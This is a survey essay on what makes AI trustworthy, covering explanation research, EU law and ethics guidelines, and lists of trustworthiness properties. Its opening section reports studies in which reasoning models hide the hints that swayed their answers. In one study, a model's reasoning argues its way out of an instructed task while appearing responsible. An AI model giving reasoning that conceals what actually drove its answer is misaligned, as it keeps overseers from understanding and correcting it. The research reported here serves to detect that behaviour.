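Researchers test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful by planting a hint. They ask the model a question, then ask it again with an added remark, for example that a Stanford professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning models may still be an improvement,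 since *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that they mention such hints significantly more often than non-reasoning models.

Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights and six types of hint. A hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these (69.7%). The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

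DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this test, nearly twice its result in Anthropic's, so the rates depend heavily on the questions, the hints and the judge. Young's main judge was another language model. When a two-stage procedure judged the same material, GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 84.9% to 94.7%, while OLMo-3.1-32B-Think's fell from 81.0% to 71.9%. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers to an identical prompt. Some of the switches may therefore have had nothing to do with the hint, and in those cases it was correct for the chain of thought not to mention the hint.

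Final answers are less informative than the reasoning behind them, and many products show users only the answer or a summary of the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a keyword search of these 12 models' output, which found acknowledgements of the hint in 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Keywords are a crude measure, since a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it.

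A chain of thought can also mislead even when it gives a reason. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied models instructed to stay faithful to a source text. On one set of texts, 65.1% of the chains of thought from a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation, and the model then departed from it. Someone who read the reasoning without the original instruction would see a responsible argument and no sign that the model had abandoned its task.

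*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be self-consistent, describes a different test that involves changing the factors presented as decisive in the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. Developers could also train models on this test. For now, a chain of thought can give investigators a lead, but they still have to confirm it by experiment. Huang and colleagues call a system trustworthy only if "any of its behaviour can be well explained". Chains of thought that omit a known influence in three cases out of ten fall well short of that standard.

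### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Even a faithful explanation is useful in practice only if it changes what people do, especially when the system is wrong. The evidence on this is discouraging. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge how reliable it was but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

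*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) later tested explanations directly. People classified reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's help improved their results, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

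An interpretable model doesn't necessarily solve this problem. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some could see how the model computed its prediction, and others saw the same prediction without the workings. People who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But those who saw the workings were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

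Explanations help when they make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people followed wrong answers less often. Someone can trace a highlighted path and see that it runs into a wall, but a loan officer given a list of Shapley values can't tell from "income: 0.3" whether the applicant will repay.

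Making people think first can also help. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested 199 people and compared ordinary explanations with designs that, for example, asked them to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion. Those designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people liked them least, so a company that judges its explanations by customer satisfaction could choose the worse design.

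### Reliability without explanation

If explanations are often unfaithful and don't reliably improve decisions, a definition of trustworthiness might not need to require them. The philosopher Alex John London argued for something close to this in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding it. They trust these drugs because of trials. Doctors have also adopted treatments because a theory explained why they should work, but trials later showed that the treatments were useless or harmful. London concludes that developers should demonstrate how accurate a diagnostic system is for its intended use, and that demanding an explanation could deprive patients of a more accurate diagnosis.

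Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn this into a theory they call computational reliabilism, which holds that a doctor is justified in believing an opaque system's results if the system usually gives correct ones. Evidence of its reliability comes from verification and validation, robustness tests, the record of earlier successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They also argue that explaining one algorithm with another leads to a regress, since doctors would then need a reason to believe the second. But they don't think reliability settles what a doctor ought to do. For example, a doctor with a correct prognosis must still decide whether a frail patient should have surgery.

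Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, agrees that tools such as LIME are a poor basis for trust, but concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models instead. Her 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, argues that an explanation can't be perfectly faithful to a black box, because it would then equal the model and make the model unnecessary. She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate. Her best-known example is a short set of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, a secret commercial program that American courts use.

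Rudin's claim is strongest for tables of meaningful figures such as ages and debts. It is much weaker for X-ray images, and no one has built an interpretable model that can do what a large language model does. In those areas the choice is between an opaque system and no system at all, so London's argument applies fully.

That argument depends on trials that measure the right thing. In the 1990s, researchers trained models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Some models learned that asthma lowers the risk, because hospitals had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care and fewer of them had died as a result. A model that used this pattern to send asthmatic patients home could have killed them, yet the pattern would have matched further records from the same hospitals, so testing on those records would not have revealed the error. The researchers found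 it because one of their models consisted of readable rules. A trial of the model in use would also have revealed it, but by harming patients.

Some decisions are never tested in the way needed to show that they are reliable. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can't show that its refusals are reliable without lending to people its model rejects, which few banks want to do. Even a very accurate model makes some mistakes, and its average accuracy doesn't show a rejected applicant whether their refusal is one of them. Demonstrated reliability can therefore be enough for a scan-reading program whose results doctors later confirm, but a credit score also needs an explanation of the individual decision. European law has moved towards requiring such explanations.

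### The legal right to an explanation

Huang and colleagues write that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, "mandates" a right to explanation, but lawyers were still arguing at the time about whether it did. The closest wording is in recital 71, which mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached". Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create rights by themselves. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. It lets people ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision, but doesn't mention explanation. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Goodman and Flaxman read these provisions as creating a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed, and that people could demand only general information about how a system worked.

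In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions "a genuine right to an explanation". A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness too low, but the information the company later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good. Under the ruling, Dun & Bradstreet must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough.

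The judges also ruled that a company invoking a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret.

The survey's claim has become roughly true, but the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case, SCHUFA, the same court held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender gives it a determining role, as SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts. The GDPR doesn't give a driver the right to learn why a car swerved. It also doesn't require anyone to understand how a network works internally, which is the aim of much of the research that Huang and colleagues survey.

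Article 86 of the AI Act creates a separate right that also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring software, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand that the organisation, not the system's developer, provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

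This right, set out in Article 86, has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, at least on paper. In July the European Union adopted amendments that postpone the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 but do not change Article 86. However, the postponed rules include the one that classifies these systems as high-risk, so a rejected job applicant may have no high-risk system to ask about until then. The amendments also exempt high-risk systems already on the market by that date unless their design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. On this wording, Article 86 might never cover an old, unchanged hiring program at a private firm.

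Article 86 does not apply where other EU law already provides the right to an explanation, and Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive does so for credit scores. The directive's rules have applied since 20 November 2026 and require a clear explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a human makes the final decision. Górski doubts that technical explanations will satisfy this requirement in substance and calls them a "regulatory fiction". He wants lenders to justify a refusal by legal and social standards, much as a judge gives reasons for a verdict.

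The judges in CK's case said the purpose of the right is to let people contest decisions. They suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation, such as "with 5,000 euros more income, you would have got the loan". It helps someone who accepts the refusal and wants to do better next time. Freiesleben, Meding and König show in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) that it is much less useful to someone who thinks the refusal was a mistake.

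Suppose an explanation shows that an applicant would have had a better chance of getting a loan if she had asked for a larger one. This absurd result suggests that the model is wrong somewhere near her case, but it doesn't show that the model is wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues find the same weakness in LIME and in counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) is similarly pessimistic and proposes letting people ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions.

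Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence against a loan refusal that a bank should accept by its own standards. One kind is a false entry in the applicant's file that changed the outcome. Another is a relevant fact that the model did not use. A third is that the bank could have trained other, equally well-supported models that would have approved the loan, which makes the refusal the result of an arbitrary choice between models. They argue that the GDPR already gives people some rights to such evidence. An applicant could use it without learning how the network works.

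## Lawful, ethical and robust: the EU guidelines

The European Commission's summary page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), defines a trustworthy system as lawful, ethical and robust. The system must respect all applicable laws and regulations, respect ethical principles and values, and be robust both technically and in its social environment. A lending program that leaks its customers' data can meet the original formula of Huang and colleagues, but the EU guidelines exclude it because it breaks the law.

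The expert group considers each component necessary but not sufficient, as the law-firm blog Inside Privacy (2019) reports. A legal betting app that never crashes still fails on ethics if it keeps addicted gamblers playing, and a well-meant diagnostic program fails on robustness if it misreads scans from older machines.

### From principles to checklist questions

The guidelines have three levels, each more specific than the last. The first level is the three components. The second is four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means openness about what a system is for and how it reaches its decisions. The third is seven requirements that put the principles into practice. They cover human agency and oversight, robustness and safety, privacy and the handling of data, transparency, fairness and diversity, the well-being of society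 and the environment, and accountability.

The bottom level of the guidelines is a list of questions for organisations to ask themselves. More than 350 stakeholders took part in a trial of the first version, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The expert group published the revised list, ALTAI, in July 2020.

The principle of respect for human autonomy leads to the requirement of human agency and oversight, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) turns into questions. A hospital using a program that sorts patients arriving at its emergency department by urgency, for example, first states what kind of oversight it has. With a "human in the loop", someone can intervene in every decision. With a "human on the loop", people can intervene while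 the system is being designed, and they monitor it in operation. A "human in command" oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and can decide not to use it at all.

The hospital then answers four questions:

- Have the people who oversee the program had specific training in how to do so?
- Is there a way to detect and respond to undesirable effects on users or patients?
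- Is there a "stop button" or another procedure for safely aborting an operation?
- If the program learns or acts autonomously, are there special controls to reflect this?

Questions like these can expose gaps before an emergency, such as a hospital's inability to switch the program off in the middle of a shift. But most of them are about whether a measure exists rather than whether it works. For example, a nurse who has watched a 20-minute video counts as having had specific training, and a stop button won't help if that nurse has thirty seconds per patient and no reason to suspect a mistake.

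ALTAI includes both halves of Huang's formula among many other items. The robustness section contains a question about whether the system has a cybersecurity certificate, and the transparency section covers explainability. The robustness section also defines dependability in almost the same words as the 2004 paper by Avižienis and colleagues.

None of ALTAI's seven sections is about lawfulness. The group tells organisations to assess their system's effects on fundamental rights before using the list, and suggests questions about discrimination, children, data protection and freedom of expression and assembly. A hospital could complete the list without learning whether its program complies with the law on medical devices.

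### How two components became three

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) already included compliance with the law, but as part of the ethical component.

| | Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Ethical purpose, including compliance with regulation; technical robustness | Lawful; ethical; robust |
| Principles | Beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice, explicability | Respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, explicability |
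| Requirements | Ten | Seven |

The Commission received more than 500 comments on the draft. The group then combined eight of the ten requirements into four pairs, for example by joining robustness with safety, and added societal and environmental well-being. It also dropped beneficence, the principle that AI should do good, although the new requirement on well-being partly overlaps with it.

Inside Privacy lists lawfulness among the key changes in the final text. The change matters more for the structure of the definition than for its requirements. In the draft, the group called compliance with all applicable regulation an "underlying assumption". In the final text, it gives examples of relevant laws, including the GDPR, the Product Liability Directive and anti-discrimination law, and confirms that organisations must obey them. It then turns to ethics and robustness without discussing the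 legal duties further.

The guidelines do not explain what lawfulness requires, because the group had no power to make law and a summary of the rules in 28 member states would soon have been out of date. A developer who wants to know has to look elsewhere.

Law and ethics had belonged to the same component of the definition, which made it hard to describe a system that met one and violated the other. Separating them in the final text let the group acknowledge that laws are sometimes "out of step with ethical norms", and that obeying them is therefore not enough.

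### Hard cases for lawfulness

Until 1965, a married woman in France needed her husband's consent to open a bank account. Suppose a country had such a law today and a bank used a program to process applications. A program that enforced the law would be lawful but unethical, and one that ignored it would be ethical but unlawful. Neither would be trustworthy under the guidelines, so the bank couldn't have a trustworthy program for this task. The group advises society to try to bring the components into line when they conflict. Parliament could act on that advice, but the bank would still have to choose a program.

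One reply is that such conflicts should be rare in the EU, because the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is part of EU law, would probably invalidate a statute of this kind. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, a member of the expert group, makes this reply more generally in *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital* (2018). He distinguishes "hard ethics", which helps to make or change the law, from "soft ethics", which concerns what people ought to do beyond complying with it. Soft ethics makes sense only where the law is already broadly ethical. The guidelines fit this description in Europe, but governments elsewhere that adopt the definition are not bound by the Charter.

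The assumption is open to doubt even in Europe. In a 2020 article in Tagesspiegel Background, *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Thomas Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, two philosophers in the group, warned that governments such as Hungary's or Poland's could easily misuse systems that were robust, reliable and largely transparent.

Trivial breaches raise a different difficulty. A museum's chatbot might answer questions about paintings accurately, store no personal data and harm nobody, while the museum's website omits a registration number that national law requires. If trustworthiness requires compliance with all applicable laws, the chatbot isn't trustworthy, and it falls into the same category as a program that illegally sells medical records.

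The definition could ignore minor breaches, but then someone must decide which breaches are minor. It could instead count only laws that protect people who depend on the system or are affected by it. The AI Act makes a similar distinction. Article 83 deals with "formal non-compliance", such as a missing CE marking, separately from systems that endanger people. Article 82 covers the reverse case, in which a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk, and lets authorities require the company to act.

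Some AI systems are lawful in one country but not in another. Police in Dover can scan a crowd with live facial recognition to look for people on a broad watchlist. In Calais, the AI Act forbids this except for a narrow set of purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Because the EU guidelines require trustworthy AI to be lawful, the same software, making the same mistakes, could be trustworthy in Dover but not in Calais.

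This result is less strange if the definition applies to a system in use rather than to the software alone. Ferrario (2026) defends such an account in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*. On his view, an AI system's identity is determined by its function and its trustworthiness profile, his term for the requirements for working properly in its setting. Identical code with different requirements in Dover and Calais would then count as two systems. A supplier could truthfully call one of them trustworthy, but not the product in general.

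All three cases raise the question of whether legal compliance belongs in the definition of trustworthiness. One argument against including it is that companies must obey the law anyway, so including it adds no duty. An argument for including it is that courts can enforce laws, while a company can interpret ethical principles to suit itself. Without the legal component, a company could present its ethics code as a substitute for compliance.

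One possible compromise is to count obeying a law as part of trustworthiness only when the people relying on someone depend on that law being followed. A used-car dealer with an expired parking permit can still be trustworthy, but one who forges inspection certificates can't, because the buyer depends on the dealer to be honest about the car. Compliance with data protection law is part of what makes a health app trustworthy, since patients depend on the company to protect their records, while filing the company's accounts on time is a separate duty. The EU guidelines don't make this distinction, and they would need to if a regulator applied their definition literally.

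### Ethics washing and the missing red lines

Metzinger, the best-known critic of the guidelines, helped to write them. In an op-ed published when they appeared, he called them "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject. He accused industry of "ethics washing", which Klöver and Fanta explain in *No red lines* as taking part in ethical debates to postpone or prevent laws.

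Metzinger's main evidence is how the group treated its "red lines", the things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. The group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define them. After several workshops they had a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide what they are. According to Metzinger, the industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines". Neither it nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text.

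The published draft already had a milder heading, "Critical concerns raised by AI", and a note that the members disagreed about how serious the concerns were. The final text still discusses identification, covert AI, citizen scoring and weapons as examples of critical concerns. Organisations that use AI in these ways are supposed to carry out a careful ethical and legal assessment, whereas a red line would have required a city that wanted to score its citizens to abandon the plan.

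The group's membership makes Metzinger's account plausible. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 23 of the 52 members came from companies and another three from industry associations, while only four were experts in ethics. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the red lines disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl did not comment on this to the journalists. In DIGITALEUROPE's press statement *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she called the result a "breakthrough" for a very diverse group. The statement also identifies her as co-rapporteur for the assessment list.

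But industry wasn't responsible for every deletion. The draft had a section on long-term risks such as artificial consciousness and AI that improves itself. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Floridi and the ethicist Virginia Dignum, threatened to leave the group if it stayed in. The final text kept only a footnote on these risks. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on some proposed passages, shared Metzinger's disappointment with the final text and agreed with his charge of ethical whitewashing.

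Whether the guidelines delayed legislation is harder to establish. Klöver and Fanta report that the group interrupted its discussion of possible laws in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines in time. This is some evidence of a delay, though only of months. The guidelines did not prevent a law. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024.

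The Act also brought back some of the red lines. Since February 2025 it has banned certain kinds of social scoring and most live facial recognition by police in public places. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. It doesn't apply to military AI, so it doesn't include the proposed red line on autonomous weapons.

Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the expert group, defended its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), arguing that voluntary guidelines can complement regulation without replacing it. The draft supports her on the group's intentions, since it states that the guidelines are neither a substitute for regulation nor meant to deter it. But Metzinger's complaint is about how companies use an ethical debate, and a disclaimer does little to change that.

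Wagner's *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* suggests criteria for telling serious ethical commitments from evasive ones, including participation by outsiders, independent oversight, respect for fundamental rights and a clear account of how the commitments relate to the law. The guidelines do fairly well on participation and rights. They make clear that the law remains binding, but give little help when law and ethics conflict. They do worst on oversight, because nobody checks whether a company that claims to follow them does.

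ALTAI didn't change this. It doesn't guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements, and it lets organisations choose the questions that seem relevant. The Insight Centre's *How to complete ALTAI*, the instructions for the online version, says that only the user can see the results. A company is more likely to admit a weakness if its customers won't read about it, but a hospital choosing between two suppliers can't learn much from the fact that both have completed the list. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, require a company to convince an outside authority.

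Critics also disagree about how vague the guidelines are. Metzinger calls them "deliberately vague" in *Expert commentary*, extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Klöver and Fanta, who are critical in other respects, find the details "remarkably concrete", such as the call for a fundamental rights assessment before development begins. The guidelines are much less helpful on explanations. Under them, people should be able to demand an explanation when a system has a major effect on their lives, but there is no account of how a company could provide one for an opaque model. Some vagueness is hard to avoid in a text that applies to both song recommendations and cancer treatment, but it means that two companies can read the same requirement differently and both say they meet it.

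In 2019 Metzinger dismissed the talk of trustworthy AI as decoration for an investment strategy. The commercial aim was explicit in the draft, which proposed using ethics to develop "a unique brand of AI", and Stix (2021) describes "ethical AI" as the EU's way of distinguishing itself from America and China. Yet in an interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre (2021), Metzinger called the basic European idea exactly right and described how trustworthy technology could become Europe's selling point. He had wanted binding and enforceable rules from the start.

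### What "trustworthy" means in the AI Act

Article 1 of the AI Act states that one of the law's purposes is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". Article 3 defines dozens of terms but not "trustworthy", so its meaning has to come from the recitals and from what the law requires.

Recital 27 lists the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". It encourages companies and standards bodies to take them into account, and states that they should serve as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct. Recital 165 encourages companies whose systems are not high-risk to adopt some or all of the rules for high-risk systems. It also suggests that all companies apply elements of the guidelines. A company can therefore comply fully with the Act while ignoring much of what the expert group considered necessary for trustworthiness.

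Several of the requirements did become law for high-risk systems, however. Article 14, for example, covers the question about a stop button. It requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and can remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The emergency department would now have to make sure that the nurse was able to overrule the program.

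Other articles cover data governance, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. No article is devoted to fairness, which is covered mainly by the duty to examine data for bias. Measures for environmental well-being remain largely voluntary.

The Act also keeps a good deal of self-assessment. Providers check their own compliance before selling most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as hiring software. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and many products that already needed outside approval, such as medical devices. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh had called assessment before sale the best idea in the Commission's 2020 plans, but objected that it covered only high-risk uses, since companies could then sell anything not labelled high-risk without a check.

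Approval before sale doesn't settle whether a system needs a new assessment after an update. Ferrario describes a hospital triage program that passed its tests and was then retrained nightly on new patients during an outbreak. The provider also added fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation. Accuracy stayed stable and the provider insisted that the program was still the same, but many clinicians disagreed and wanted a full new assessment. Under the Act, the need for one depends on whether the changes amount to a "substantial modification". Ferrario wants companies to report trustworthiness in a standard form that auditors can compare over time.

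Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the missing detail. At the Commission's request, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC is writing standards for the Act. Once the EU has recognised a standard, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. One draft, titled "AI trustworthiness framework", deals with record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, which is a much narrower idea of trustworthiness than the one in the guidelines.

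The European bodies have also adopted an international vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, which defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholder expectations in a verifiable way". The definition does not mention law or ethics. If a company counts only its advertisers as stakeholders, a home camera that sends them every recording could meet the definition.

The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025, and the first of the main drafts went out for public comment that October. A month later the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards weren't ready. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the Annex III rules to December 2027 and the rules for AI in regulated products to August 2028.

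The delay shows that a system's lawfulness can depend on when it is first sold as well as where. Suppose that in November 2027 a private company starts selling a hiring program that staff have no practical way to overrule, and in January 2028 a rival launches an identical one. Because the Act exempts unchanged systems already on the market, its oversight rules would apply only to the rival's program, even though an applicant has equal reason to distrust both.

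### Acceptable risk and trustworthiness

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt raise a more basic objection in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), arguing that the EU has confused trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk.

1. The Act promises to promote trustworthy AI.
2. It pursues this aim by regulating risk, and allows companies to sell high-risk systems once the remaining risks are acceptable.
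3. It therefore treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable.
4. But whether a risk is acceptable and whether a system deserves trust are different questions.

They conclude that the EU is promising more than the law can deliver, and that people's trust in AI may not match how trustworthy it is.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. Article 1 contains the promise, and Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9 doesn't specify who makes that judgment, but in most cases it will initially be the provider. Besides managing risk, the Act bans some practices outright and gives people certain rights, such as the right to an explanation in Article 86. But for most high-risk systems, acceptable risk is a condition of reaching the market.

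The third step is more debatable. A defender of the Act can cite Recital 27, which contrasts the binding, risk-based rules with the broader guidelines. On this reading, legislators knew that trustworthiness involved more than acceptable risk and left the rest to voluntary action. Recital 64 weakens this reading, because it presents the mandatory requirements as a means of ensuring "a high level of trustworthiness" in high-risk systems. The Act doesn't clearly separate trustworthiness from acceptable risk, so Laux and colleagues are at least right that it invites confusion between them.

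The fourth step depends on what trust is. If risk-assessment theories of trust are correct, a law that makes risks low enough also makes systems trustworthy, and there is no confusion. Most philosophers reject these theories, but a regulator might reasonably prefer a standard that doesn't require it to judge a company's goodwill.

Even so, the fourth step can be defended without a theory of goodwill, because a risk can be acceptable to one person and not to another. Suppose the triage program sees 100,000 patients a year and wrongly sends 100 emergencies to the back of the queue. The overall error rate is 0.1%, which the provider and the hospital might accept. But suppose 80 of those mistakes affect the 10,000 patients who are over 80. Their error rate is 0.8%, about 36 times the rate for everyone else. An 85-year-old could agree that the hospital is better off with the program and still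 have good reason not to trust it.

Article 9 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring providers to consider effects on vulnerable groups, but it doesn't give those groups a say in what is acceptable. In *How the EU Can Achieve Legally Trustworthy AI* (2021), Smuha and colleagues made a related criticism of the proposed Act, arguing that the legal framework must itself deserve trust, which requires a proper allocation of responsibility for harm, effective enforcement and democratic participation. These requirements give lawfulness, the first component of the guidelines, some of the content that the expert group left out.

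The warning about public trust needs different evidence. Laux and colleagues base it on a review of research about trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, and they are unsure whether the Act will make citizens trust AI more. Misplaced trust would be more dangerous than misplaced distrust. Many people may read a CE marking as a sign that they can trust a system, but it is only the provider's declaration that the system meets the legal requirements, often based on the provider's own assessment.

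## Lists of aspects: safety, fairness, privacy and the rest

The EU's expert group defined trustworthy AI in general terms and then spelled out the definition in a list of seven requirements. A multi-aspect framework instead defines a trustworthy system as one that has the listed properties, so the definition depends entirely on which properties are listed.

A typical list comes from Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy AI: A Computational Perspective*, a survey of technical methods. It has six aspects:

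| Aspect | What it requires | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and robustness | Stable, accurate results even when inputs are noisy or an attacker has altered them | Share of test inputs the system still gets right after an attack program has made the most damaging small change it can find |
| Non-discrimination and fairness | No unfair bias against groups or individuals | Difference between two groups' approval rates |
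| Explainability | An account of decisions that the people concerned can understand | How far the output moves when a tester removes the inputs that the explanation calls important |
| Privacy | No leaks of private information | How often an attacker can tell whether a given person's record was in the training data |
| Accountability and auditability | Outsiders can assess the system, and someone answers for its failures | Share of past failures that an auditor can trace to a responsible person or company |
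| Environmental well-being | Limited energy use and little pollution | Energy used, multiplied by the carbon emissions per unit of energy |

Such measures usually capture only part of an aspect. Suppose a bank's program approves 60% of men and 45% of women. The bank could close the gap by approving extra women at random, but it would then treat two women with identical finances differently. Wing lists equality between groups and similar treatment of similar individuals among many reasonable notions of fairness, and this bank would satisfy only the first.

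Privacy has a stricter mathematical definition, called differential privacy. It limits how much any one person's record can affect the result of training. A training method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

With ε = 0.1, adding someone's record can make a result at most 10.5% more likely. Researchers often train image and language models with ε = 8, which can make a result up to 2,981 times as likely. Actual leaks are usually far smaller than this limit allows, but a supplier who promises "differential privacy" without stating ε guarantees very little.

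Liu and colleagues also define trustworthy AI in one sentence, as AI that brings people benefits and convenience "with no threat or risk of harm". No useful machine meets that standard, and their grouping of desirable properties is more helpful. From a technical perspective, a system should be accurate, robust and explainable. From a user's perspective, it should be available, easy to use, safe and private, and people should control how much it decides on its own. From a social perspective, it should be law-abiding, ethical, fair, accountable and environmentally friendly.

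That makes thirteen properties. Liu and colleagues call accuracy the most basic motivation for building AI, but they don't list it separately among their six aspects. The grouping roughly indicates who would notice a failure. Engineers can find inaccuracy by testing and users notice when a service is down, but a rejected applicant can't detect unfairness without figures on other applicants.

### Five lists compared

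Other lists serve different purposes. *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices* (Li et al., 2021) is a guide for practitioners that follows a system from data collection to monitoring in use. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Besides its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, it describes four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. To carry these out, a hospital that uses triage software would put someone in charge of the risks, work out whom the software's errors could hurt, test for those errors and act on the results.

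TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark, applies a list of aspects to large language models. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) covers AI systems that revise both themselves and the procedure they use to do so.

| | Liu and colleagues | Li and colleagues | NIST | TrustLLM | Pu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Non-discrimination and fairness | Fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Fairness | Fairness |
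| Privacy | Privacy | Privacy protection | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy | Privacy and data governance |
| Accountability | Accountability and auditability | Accountability | Accountable | Accountability | Accountability and governance |
| Openness | Explainability | Explainability; transparency | Transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency | Transparency and interpretability |
| Robustness | Joined with safety | Robustness | Part of "valid and reliable" | Robustness | Robustness |
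| Correct results | – | Generalisation | Valid and reliable | Truthfulness | Validity, reliability and truthfulness |
| Safety | Joined with robustness | – | Safe | Safety | Behavioural safety |
| Security | – | – | Secure and resilient | – | System security and resilience |
| Ethics | – | – | – | Machine ethics | Value alignment |
| Human control | – | – | – | – | Human control and corrigibility |
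| Reproducibility | – | Reproducibility | – | – | – |
| Environment | Environmental well-being | – | – | – | – |

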